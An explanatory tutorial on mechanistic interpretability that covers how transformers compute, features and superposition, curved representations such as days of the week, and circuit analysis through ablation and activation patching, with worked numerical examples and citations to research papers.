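# Introduction to Mechanistic Interpretability: Features, Circuits and Superposition in Transformers

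## What mechanistic interpretability studies and how a transformer works

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which researchers try to work out what computation a trained neural network performs by examining the numbers inside it. Some of these numbers are weights (also called parameters), which are fixed by training. The rest are activations, which the network computes for each input. Researchers can print out all of these numbers, but it is hard to tell what they represent.

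Researchers in mechanistic interpretability compare their work to reverse engineering software. A compiler turns source code, which has named variables and a visible structure, into a binary, a long run of machine instructions without those names. Reverse engineers try to reconstruct something readable from the binary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) proposed doing the same with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Unlike a compiled program, however, a neural network never had source code, because gradient descent produced it by adjusting the weights until the predictions improved. Researchers therefore have to find out case by case whether a readable version exists.

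Many other interpretability methods only relate a network's inputs to its outputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of these methods that score each input word by its effect on a prediction, for instance by deleting the word and measuring how much the predicted probability changes. Such a score can show that the word "not" affected the prediction, but it doesn't show how the network used the word.

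Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, argues for studying a network's weights because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word pieces, there are roughly 10⁴⁷ different texts only ten pieces long, so no one can learn what a language model does by trying them all. Researchers can instead study the model's behaviour close to a single input, or they can read its weights as reverse engineers read a program's code. Like code, the weights are a finite description of what happens on every input. Olah considers the objection that only realistic inputs matter, and answers that these still vary in a great many ways (any object might enter a photograph from any side). Olah also accepts the argument's unwelcome consequence that interpreting a network should be at least as hard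 as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

### The five texts

The ideas in this report come mainly from five texts that the AI company Anthropic published over nine months on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* website. They continued a line of work that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) had introduced for image-recognition networks.

- 22 December 2021: in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues asked whether one can read, from the weights of transformers with two layers at most, the algorithms that those models run.
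- 8 March 2022: Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, asked whether a single mechanism, the induction head, accounts for most of a model's ability to predict better as it receives more of a text.
- 27 June 2022: Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, asked whether a change to one function inside the network would leave more of its neurons with a meaning that people can name.
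- 27 June 2022: Olah, in the informal note on variables and bases, asked what a reverse engineer has to understand about a network before its weights make sense.
- 14 September 2022: Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked how and when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

The induction-heads paper sometimes carries a later date in reference lists, because Olsson and colleagues posted a second copy in September 2022.

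### From text to probabilities

Jurafsky and Martin's widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2025) calls the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. The kind discussed here takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the same word can be divided differently in different places. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is a single token when a space precedes it but splits into "R" and "alph" when none does, as at the start of a paragraph.

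A transformer first looks up each input token in the embedding, a table that holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. They then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (also called a feed-forward layer). Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position, and the running total that passes through the model is called the residual stream.

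At the top, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits, one raw score per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function makes probabilities of them. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

p(i) = exp(logit i) / sum over all j of exp(logit j)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the probabilities.

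Nearly everything between embedding and unembedding uses the dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite directions. For example, the dot product of (3, 0) with (2, 0) is 6, with (0, 2) is 0 and with (−2, 0) is −6. The dot product therefore measures how well two vectors align, though it also depends on their lengths.

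Attention is the part of the model that moves information from one token position to another. An attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query encodes what kind of token would be relevant to the present position, the key encodes what kind of token a position holds, and the value encodes what the head will copy from there. The head then goes through these steps:

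1. It takes the dot product of the present position's query with the key of every position up to and including the present one. (Models usually divide these scores by a constant that depends on the length of the key.)
2. It applies softmax to the scores, which gives attention weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the values in those proportions, multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix to restore the full length, and adds the result to the vector at the present position.

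The MLP layer moves nothing between positions. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the position's vector with its own input weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The simplest such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Modern transformers often use GeLU, a smoother function of similar shape. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies it by the neuron's output weights and adds the result to the vector. With ReLU, the layer as a whole is

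MLP(x) = W_out · ReLU(W_in · x + b)

Without the nonlinear function, the two matrices would multiply into one, and no neuron could stay at zero until two conditions were both met.

### One sentence through two blocks

This example uses the text "Ice is not" and a model small enough to build by hand. The model's vocabulary has five tokens: "Ice", "is", "not", "cold" and "hot". Its vectors have four coordinates, which stand for noun, verb, cold subject and negation, in that order. A trained model's coordinates don't come with such labels. Each block has one head and one neuron. The example omits layer normalization, a rescaling step that real models apply before each layer.

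| Stage | "Ice" | "is" | "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Block 1, after attention | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Block 1, after MLP | (1, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |
| Block 2, after attention | not needed | not needed | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Block 2, after MLP | not needed | not needed | (0, 0, −1, 1) |

In the first block, the head's matrices give a verb the query (10, 0) and a noun the key (1, 0). At "is", the dot product is 10 with the key of "Ice" and 0 with the key of "is" itself, which is (0, 0). Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the head copies almost entirely from "Ice". It copies the third coordinate, so the position of "is" now carries the information that the subject is cold. At "not", the query is (0, 10), which matches only the key of "not" itself, (0, 1). The third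 coordinate there is zero, so nothing changes. "Ice" has no earlier token to attend to, so it attends to itself and doubles its own third coordinate, which has no effect on what follows.

The neuron in the first block has input weights (0, 0, 1, 2) and a bias of −2, so it activates only when a cold subject and a negation are present at the same position. At "is" the sum is 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. At "not" the sum is 2 − 2 = 0, because the information about the subject has not yet reached that position. The output at "Ice" is also 0.

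The second block has a head that matches negations with verbs. At "not", the head puts nearly all its attention on "is" and copies the 1 that "is" received in the first block. The second block's neuron has the same input weights and bias as the first block's. This time the sum is 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, so the neuron is active. Its output weight subtracts 2 from the third coordinate, changing it from 1 to −1.

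Each token's logit is the dot product of the final vector (0, 0, −1, 1) with that token's unembedding vector. The unembedding vector for "hot" is (0, 0, −2, 1), so its logit is 3. The one for "cold" is (0, 0, 2, 1), so its logit is −1. The other three tokens have logits of 0. Softmax converts these logits into probabilities of 86% for "hot", 2% for "cold", and 4% for each of the others.

Deleting "not" from the text changes the model's prediction to "cold", which an input-output method would also discover. The mechanistic account adds the steps inside the model. The first head carries the subject's temperature to the verb, the second carries it on to "not", and one neuron reverses it. This account also yields a testable prediction. If the second block's neuron were held at zero and the text left unchanged, the final vector would be (0, 0, 1, 1), the two logits would swap, and "cold" would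 get the 86% probability. GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, has 96 layers compared with two here, and its parts are not labeled.

### Weights as instructions, activations as variables

Olah's note is about the missing names and works out the software comparison in detail. The weights correspond to the program's binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the contents of memory while the program runs. An earlier version of the comparison appears in the work on image models. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compared weights to assembly instructions and neurons to registers (small storage slots in a processor), which a reverse engineer has to name.

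A weight is hard to interpret without knowing what it connects, just as the line of code y = x + 5 is hard to interpret without knowing what x and y stand for. Variables get their meaning from how the rest of the program uses them, so a reader has to work out the variables and the code together. In the example above, the weight of −2 connects a neuron to a coordinate. A reader who knows that the neuron detects a negated cold subject, and that the coordinate records a cold subject, can interpret the weight as the rule that negation reverses temperature. But finding out what the neuron detects required looking at its input weights and the vectors they multiply.

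*Softmax Linear Units*, by Elhage and colleagues, argues that activations matter even if the weights describe the network completely, because a weight makes sense only to someone who understands the activations it links. The paper adds that a network has far fewer activations than weights, so understanding the activations is more likely to help explain the rest.

Another problem is that memory is not already divided into variables. A reverse engineer with a long string of bits must decide where each variable starts and ends before working out what it means. Olah argues that anyone interpreting a vector of activations must make the same decision. In the hand-built model, the division into four coordinates was there from the start.

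Researchers can avoid the problem in a transformer that has attention layers but no MLP layers. Everything in such a model apart from the attention weights is linear, so one can multiply the matrices together until only input tokens and output logits remain, and people already know what those mean. Elhage and colleagues relied on this in the founding paper of December 2021, but they acknowledged that MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because each MLP neuron applies a nonlinear function, the matrices can't be multiplied together in the same way, and researchers have to find the pieces into which the activations divide.

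## Features: what a network represents and in what form

Activations divide into pieces that researchers call features. In the hand-built model above, "the subject is cold" was a feature with its own coordinate. In trained networks, researchers have found neurons that respond to curves in images, neurons that respond to individual famous people, and a direction among word vectors that separates male words from female ones. In each case the network represents a property of the input, but it is difficult to say exactly which properties should count as features.

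### Three working definitions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and found a problem with each.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. Suppose a network computes one number for how strongly an image shows a cat and another for how strongly it shows a car. Under this definition, the sum and difference of the two numbers are features just as much as the numbers themselves, even though "cat" and "car" seem to be basic units for describing images and "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of them.

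Alternatively, a feature could be any property that people can understand. That would exclude "cat plus car", but it would also exclude real but unfamiliar properties. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. That structure wouldn't count as a feature until someone understood it.

Elhage and colleagues wrote their paper with another definition in mind, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many vision models above a certain size. Elhage and colleagues admit that the definition is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply where researchers most need it, when they suspect that a feature is hidden in a neuron with several meanings. Even very large networks may leave many features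 without a neuron of their own, so researchers can't know how large a network to train in order to check. Elhage and colleagues did not yet commit to any definition, since definitions often change as research proceeds.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on related behaviour. This definition doesn't mention larger networks, and researchers can test for the causal effect by strengthening or suppressing the structure and checking whether the behaviour changes. Passing the test doesn't prove that the structure is the model's only representation of the concept. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a model more or less likely to refuse requests, but the model may also represent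 refusal elsewhere and in other forms.

### Strength times direction

"Geometric structure" leaves the shape open. The usual assumption is that a feature is a direction, and this is known as the linear representation hypothesis. When several features are active, the network adds up their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

activation vector = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here W₁ is the direction of feature 1, which is the same for every input, and x₁ is the strength of that feature on the current input.

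Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let the direction (0.6, 0.8) stand for "this text is French" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "this text is a legal document". Both vectors have length 1 and they are at right angles. If a text is French with strength 2 and legal with strength 1, the activation vector is

2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 2.2)

A later layer can get the strengths back by taking dot products. The dot product of (0.4, 2.2) with the French direction is 0.24 + 1.76 = 2, and with the legal direction it is −0.32 + 1.32 = 1.

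The dot products give each feature's exact strength because the two directions are at right angles. If the legal direction were (1, 0) instead, the activation vector would be (2.2, 1.6), and the dot products would be 2.6 for French and 2.2 for legal. Each would include 0.6 times the strength of the other feature. This false signal is called interference, and some of it is unavoidable when a network has more features than dimensions.

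The word "linear" describes only the step from features to activations, and the features can be complicated functions of the input. For instance, no weighted sum of pixel values will reliably detect a dog, but a network that has detected one in its earlier layers can represent the result along a single direction.

Elhage and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. First, a neuron computes a dot product, so its output rises as the input matches a pattern more closely. Second, a neuron in the next layer can read a linearly stored feature in one step if its weights point along the feature's direction. With any other kind of storage, the network would first have to decode the feature. Third, directions help a network generalize. If the "French" feature adds the same vector to the representation of every French text, whatever a later layer learns about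 French from legal documents also applies to recipes.

Other kinds of storage are possible. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to pack two numbers x and y, both between 0 and 1, into a single number t:

t = (floor(Zx) + y) / Z

The floor function rounds down to a whole number, and Z sets how finely the scheme records x. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, t is (3 + 0.52) / 10 = 0.352. The first decimal digit gives x to one place, and the remaining digits give y. But ReLU neurons can only approximate the floor function's sudden jumps, using steep slopes. Elhage and colleagues estimate that the scheme needs about 36 neurons for packing and unpacking before it beats linear storage. The network would also have to unpack the numbers before doing most computation with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore doubt that networks use such schemes widely, though they say their view of how the schemes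 would compare with linear storage in large models is only intuition.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue mathematically that a network that has learned a classification task perfectly must linearly represent the underlying variables that generate its data. They assume that such variables exist, that all of them matter for the task, and that the network's representation preserves them. They acknowledge that the first assumption is somewhat controversial. The argument also requires perfect learning, which trained networks do not achieve.

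### Word vectors, elephants and Othello

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis is older than transformers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that they could do arithmetic with word embeddings:

V("king") − V("man") + V("woman") = V("queen")

Directions for royalty and gender would explain why "king" − "man" + "woman" lands near "queen". Suppose the first coordinate of a word's vector is 1 for royal and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 for male and −1 for female. Then "king" is (1, 1), "man" is (0, 1) and "woman" is (0, −1). The result is (1, 1) − (0, 1) + (0, −1) = (1, −1), the vector for a female royal. Real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and the result only comes close to "queen".

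Klindt and colleagues tried a similar sum with images. They gave a vision transformer pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The activation vectors for the two separate pictures added up to roughly the vector for the combined one. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than their baseline, the similarity between the two separate pictures. Adding raw pixels instead did not significantly beat the baseline. The test was small, and two objects side by side may be an easy case.

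The board game Othello provided a harder case, which Neel Nanda described in a comment on Elhage and colleagues' paper. Researchers had trained a transformer to predict legal moves from the moves so far, without giving it a picture of the board. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property from a network's activations, to work out whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which can only take dot products, failed, but a probe with a hidden layer succeeded. When the researchers edited the activations so that this probe's output matched a different board, the transformer predicted moves that were legal on the new board. It seemed to be using features that it did not store as directions.

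Olah suggested that the transformer might be storing a different set of features linearly, and Nanda found them. Because the transformer plays both sides, it represents each square as holding the current player's colour or the opponent's. Whether a square is black depends on both whose piece it holds and whose turn it is, and a single dot product can't combine the two. Linear probes for "my colour" and "opponent's colour" worked, and Nanda could edit the transformer's representation of the board by changing activations along the probes' directions.

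This is good evidence, because Olah made the prediction when the results pointed the other way. The episode also shows why the hypothesis is hard to refute. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on how one defines the features, so when a linear probe fails, a defender can always suggest that it was trained to detect the wrong ones. Nanda's answer is convincing because the new features are simple and editing them had the expected effect.

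### When a single coordinate means something

In the French legal text example, neither coordinate of (0.4, 2.2) meant anything by itself. Suppose each feature had its own coordinate instead. The activation vector would then be (2, 1), and the next layer could read the strength of "French" with the weights (1, 0). Rotating both vectors by about 53 degrees turns (2, 1) into (0.4, 2.2) and (1, 0) into (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 2 before and after the rotation, so the rest of the network receives the same number.

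The same is true of a whole word embedding. One can multiply it by any invertible matrix M and multiply the weights that read it by M⁻¹. This changes the embedding's coordinates but not the model's output for any input, so there is no reason to expect the 217th coordinate of a word vector to mean anything. Researchers have to find meaningful directions in some other way, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman". Elhage and colleagues put the residual stream in the same category.

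A ReLU layer doesn't allow this freedom. ReLU turns the vector (2, −1) into (2, 0). Rotating (2, −1) by the same 53 degrees first gives (2, 1). Both coordinates are now positive, so ReLU doesn't change them, and rotating back gives (2, −1) again. The second coordinate is still −1 instead of 0, so everything after the layer will compute something different.

ReLU has this effect because it acts on each coordinate separately, which makes the coordinate axes different from all other directions. Elhage and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for its coordinates. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, because the network can then apply the nonlinear function to one feature at a time. Even so, features often don't line up with neurons, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated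 things.

### The ladder of four properties

Elhage and colleagues sum up these ideas as four properties that a representation can have, from the least strict to the most:

1. **Decomposable.** The activations divide into features, and the meaning of each feature doesn't depend on the values of the others. A network that sees four shapes in four colours could have four shape features and four colour features, with "red" meaning the same for a triangle as for a square.
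2. **Linear.** Each feature has a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of strength times direction.
3. **Not in superposition.** If W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, then WᵀW, the table of dot products between all pairs of directions, has an inverse. In that case a linear calculation can recover every strength exactly.
4. **Aligned with neurons.** Each feature's direction has only one nonzero coordinate, so the feature has a neuron to itself. This requires a privileged basis.

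The French and legal directions have the first three properties. Adding a third feature with the direction (0, 1) would remove the third property, because there are only two dimensions. French at strength 0.8 and legal at strength 0.6 add up to (0, 1), the same vector that the new feature produces alone at strength 1. A later layer would receive the same input in both cases, so it could not respond differently to them.

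Elhage and colleagues expect most representations to be decomposable and linear, but only some to be free of superposition or aligned with neurons. They consider decomposability the most important of these four properties because it lets people understand a network one part at a time.

### Days of the week in a circle

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions are the best description of every concept, from a weak version, in which they are the best description of some. Linear probes work for many concepts in many models, and researchers can change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction to its activations, which supports the weak version. Barez and colleagues list a good deal of evidence against the strong version and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal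 law.

The most closely studied counterexample is the days of the week. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two language models with public weights, represent the days as points around a circle, in calendar order. The months form another circle.

Engels and colleagues give a criterion for when a two-dimensional feature can be described as two ordinary features, one for each axis. The feature is reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds of parts that never occur together. A circle doesn't split in either way. A point's horizontal position narrows its vertical position to two possibilities, so the two are not independent,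 and at most points both are nonzero. Real activations never meet the definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close they came.

They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 questions correctly, and Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, the two models answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. Engels and colleagues then changed the activation vector at the word "Monday", moving its position on the circle to that of another day and replacing the rest of the vector with an average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector with the one for the other day. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so a model can have them without being able to use them for this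 arithmetic.

In a reply in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had confused the claim that each feature has a single dimension with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah considers the second claim much more important. It requires that features combine by addition and that a feature becomes more intense when its vector grows longer.

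A circle can meet both requirements. The vector for Tuesday can be added to the vectors of other features, and a stronger "Tuesday" lies further from the centre on the ray through Tuesday's point. Each ray has a fixed meaning and behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature, so probes and added vectors still work. The whole circle is a multidimensional feature made up of a continuous family of rays. Engels and colleagues agreed in a later version of their paper that their circles are linear in this broader sense.

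It is not always clear whether to call something one multidimensional feature or several ordinary features that happen to form a ring. Olah proposed checking whether the space between the points on the ring is meaningful. For example, if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues had already found a hint of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday.

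### Moving along the curve

In 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire argued that curved representations are common and that researchers who ignore them lose control of the model. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small network that receives an image of a car in a valley and an instruction to accelerate left or right, then predicts the next image. The activation vectors for the car's different positions formed a curve, with neighbouring positions next to each other. When the researchers moved the activation in a straight line from one position to another, the predicted image became garbled. Sometimes the line crossed another part of the curve, and the car jumped to the position represented there. When they moved the activation along the curve instead, the car moved smoothly up and down the hill.

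Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did the same with days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged the activations for each day and drew a smooth curve through the seven averages. They then moved the model's activation from one day to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. The model's answer passed through the days in order when they followed the curve. When they used the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some experiments unrelated words became more likely than any proper answer near the midpoint.

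The geometry of a circle may explain this. Tuesday and Friday are three sevenths of a circle apart, or about 154 degrees. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 22% of the way from the centre to the edge, far from the position of any day.

Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities and compared distances along the two curves. The correlation was 0.99 for days of the week and 0.999 for people's ages. When they measured the distances between activations in a straight line instead, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.36.

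These results are evidence against the idea that a model stores the day of the week as a strength along one direction. They don't contradict Olah's broader version, which is about how different features combine and doesn't imply that the point halfway between two days has a meaning. Goodfire acknowledges that "linear" has several definitions, some of which allow curves.

The choice of description still matters in practice, because the main tool for finding features, the sparse autoencoder, finds single directions. In one language model, Goodfire found a curve along which words were ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder split this curve among 23 directions, and none of their automatically generated labels, such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", mentioned rhyme. Goodfire adds that researchers can reconstruct a curve from such directions if they consider them together.

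The days of the week, however, may not be a good example of a continuous curve. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, used the same method to fit a circle in Llama 3.1 8B and examined the gaps between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues had changed the activations at layer 28, close to the output, and the model's behaviour shifted smoothly. When Gupta and colleagues changed them at layer 2, the behaviour hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states.

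They also ran what amounts to Olah's midnight test. Adding a clock time to a prompt moved the activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large movement in a direction away from the circle made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. The model therefore represents the time of day in a direction almost at right angles to the circle.

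Sentences that were uncertain about the day didn't produce activations in the gaps between the rays either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed on the ray of one of the two days but moved towards the centre. When the sentence favoured neither day, the activation was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain. This roughly matches Olah's rule about intensity, if a less certain "Monday" counts as a weaker one.

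By Olah's criterion, the days of the week therefore look more like seven ordinary features arranged in a ring than like one continuous feature. Gupta and colleagues point out that this may be because there are only seven days, and they leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. Goodfire's car is a stronger candidate for a curved feature, since a car can be anywhere along the hill.

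## Circuits: how features are computed from other features

A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers look for circuits because a catalogue of features, as Barez and colleagues point out, describes activations in isolation and leaves out how the network turns the features of one layer into those of the next. The hand-built model contained one circuit, made up of the coordinates for a cold subject and for negation and the neuron that detected the two together.

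A circuit specifies which components take input from which others, and what information passes between them. Finding that two features are correlated isn't enough to establish this. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, which could be active on many of the same pictures although they are different features. Calling a neuron a "car detector" is also not enough, because the label describes when the neuron is active but not what makes it active. Similarly, if removing any one of three attention heads ruins a prediction, we know that all three matter but not how they are connected.

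### Three claims about image networks

*Zoom In* made three claims, with examples mostly from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. Researchers call this universality.

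Olah and colleagues called the claims speculative and modelled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which (that cells form much as crystals do) was badly wrong. They thought research on circuits could continue if universality proved false, but would have to change. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features. If it mostly failed to hold, they would have to pick a few important models and study each separately.

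### How InceptionV1 detects a car

One neuron in a fairly late layer of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its main inputs are three features from the layer before: windows, car bodies and wheels. The connection between two neurons in this kind of network is a small grid of weights, because the later neuron takes input from the earlier one at several neighbouring positions in the image. The earlier feature excites the later neuron when it appears at a position with a positive weight, and inhibits it at a position with a negative weight.

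The weights from the window detector are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, and the weights from the wheel detector are the reverse. The car-body detector excites the neuron, especially at the bottom. Someone who knows what the three inputs detect can therefore read from the weights the rule that a car has windows above and wheels below.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the negative weights do. The grid has two positions, and the neuron has a bias of −3 followed by ReLU.

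| Feature | Weight at the top | Weight at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | +2 | −2 |
| Car body | +0.5 | +1 |
| Wheels | −2 | +2 |

For an upright car whose body fills both positions, the sum is 2 + 0.5 + 1 + 2 − 3 = 2.5, so the neuron is active. For an upside-down car, it is −2 + 0.5 + 1 − 2 − 3 = −5.5, which ReLU turns into 0. For a scrapyard heap with windows, wheels and bodywork in both positions, the positive and negative weights for windows cancel out, as do those for wheels. The sum is −1.5, so the neuron stays at 0. If the negative weights were zero, the heap would produce 2.5, the same as the upright car. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) argues that the real neuron's selectivity also comes from subtracting one pathway from another, not from excitation alone.

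Some weights are harder to read because the neurons they connect have several meanings. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues note that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported two such tests. InceptionV1 has separate pathways for dogs' heads that face left and right. When the researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. They also set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers by hand, using a short program based on their account of how the network detects curves. The resulting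 curve detectors behaved much like the trained ones.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers who study transformers often treat whole attention heads and MLP layers as the parts of a circuit. They test these parts by intervening while the model runs. Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing that output with its average over many inputs (mean ablation). Activation patching replaces the output with the same component's output on a different input.

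Consider an invented network that completes "The capital of France is" or "The capital of Italy is". It has three components:

- The reader outputs 1 for France and −1 for Italy.
- The writer outputs 4 times the reader's output.
- The backup outputs 3 times the reader's output if the writer's output lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise outputs 0.

The network's score is the sum of the writer's and backup's outputs, and it represents the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The score is 4 for France and −4 for Italy.

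Activation patching takes three runs, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe:

1. Run the network on the France prompt and record every component's output.
2. Run it on the Italy prompt and record the outputs again.
3. Run it on the France prompt once more, but give one component its output from the Italy run, and let everything after it recompute.

The table gives the results of both methods on the France prompt.

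| Intervention | Reader | Writer | Backup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Reader set to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Writer set to zero | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Backup set to zero | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Writer and backup set to zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reader patched from Italy | −1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Writer patched from Italy | 1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Backup patched from Italy | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

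Normally, the writer supplies the whole score. Yet ablating the writer by setting its output to zero lowers the score only from 4 to 3, because the backup takes over. A researcher who relied on this test would conclude that the writer hardly matters. Patching the writer changes the answer to "Rome", because its output of −4 is too large in magnitude to trigger the backup. Detecting the backup requires ablating both components together, since neither method detects it when applied to the backup alone.

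Patching also works in the other direction. If the network runs on the Italy prompt with the writer's output replaced by its value from the France run, which is 4, the score becomes 4. The writer's value is therefore enough to produce "Paris", whereas the tests in the table show whether the normal value is needed.

Trained models can contain backup components. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found heads that copy the correct name into the output and ablated all of them at once. The logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout causes this, since it switches off random parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

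### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because of such backups, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Here, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average score when researchers ablate everything outside C.

- A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- It is complete if it also matches the model after damage. For every set K of the circuit's components, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small.
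- It is minimal if it has no idle parts. For every component, there should be some set K such that removing the component as well as K makes a large difference to the circuit's score.

In the invented network, the reader and writer form a perfectly faithful circuit on the France prompt, since they score 4 with the backup ablated. The circuit is not complete, because without the writer, the reader-writer circuit scores 0 while the full model scores 3. Adding the backup makes the circuit complete. The larger circuit is still minimal, because with the writer ablated, removing the backup lowers the score from 3 to 0.

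The GPT-2 circuit of Wang and colleagues reached 87% of the model's score, and each of its 26 heads made a difference of at least 1%. The circuit seemed complete when they removed heads at random or by type. But when they searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove, some sets made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 87% of the original score. So the circuit does most of the task in normal conditions, but other parts of the model can do it too.

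### Are the examples typical?

Curves and cars may be the parts of InceptionV1 that are easiest to understand. In his talk, Olah said that the team understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. That is more than a few lucky finds, but most of the network remained unexplained. Even the curve detectors, the best-studied family of neurons, had gaps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found directions that detect curves at angles no neuron had detected.

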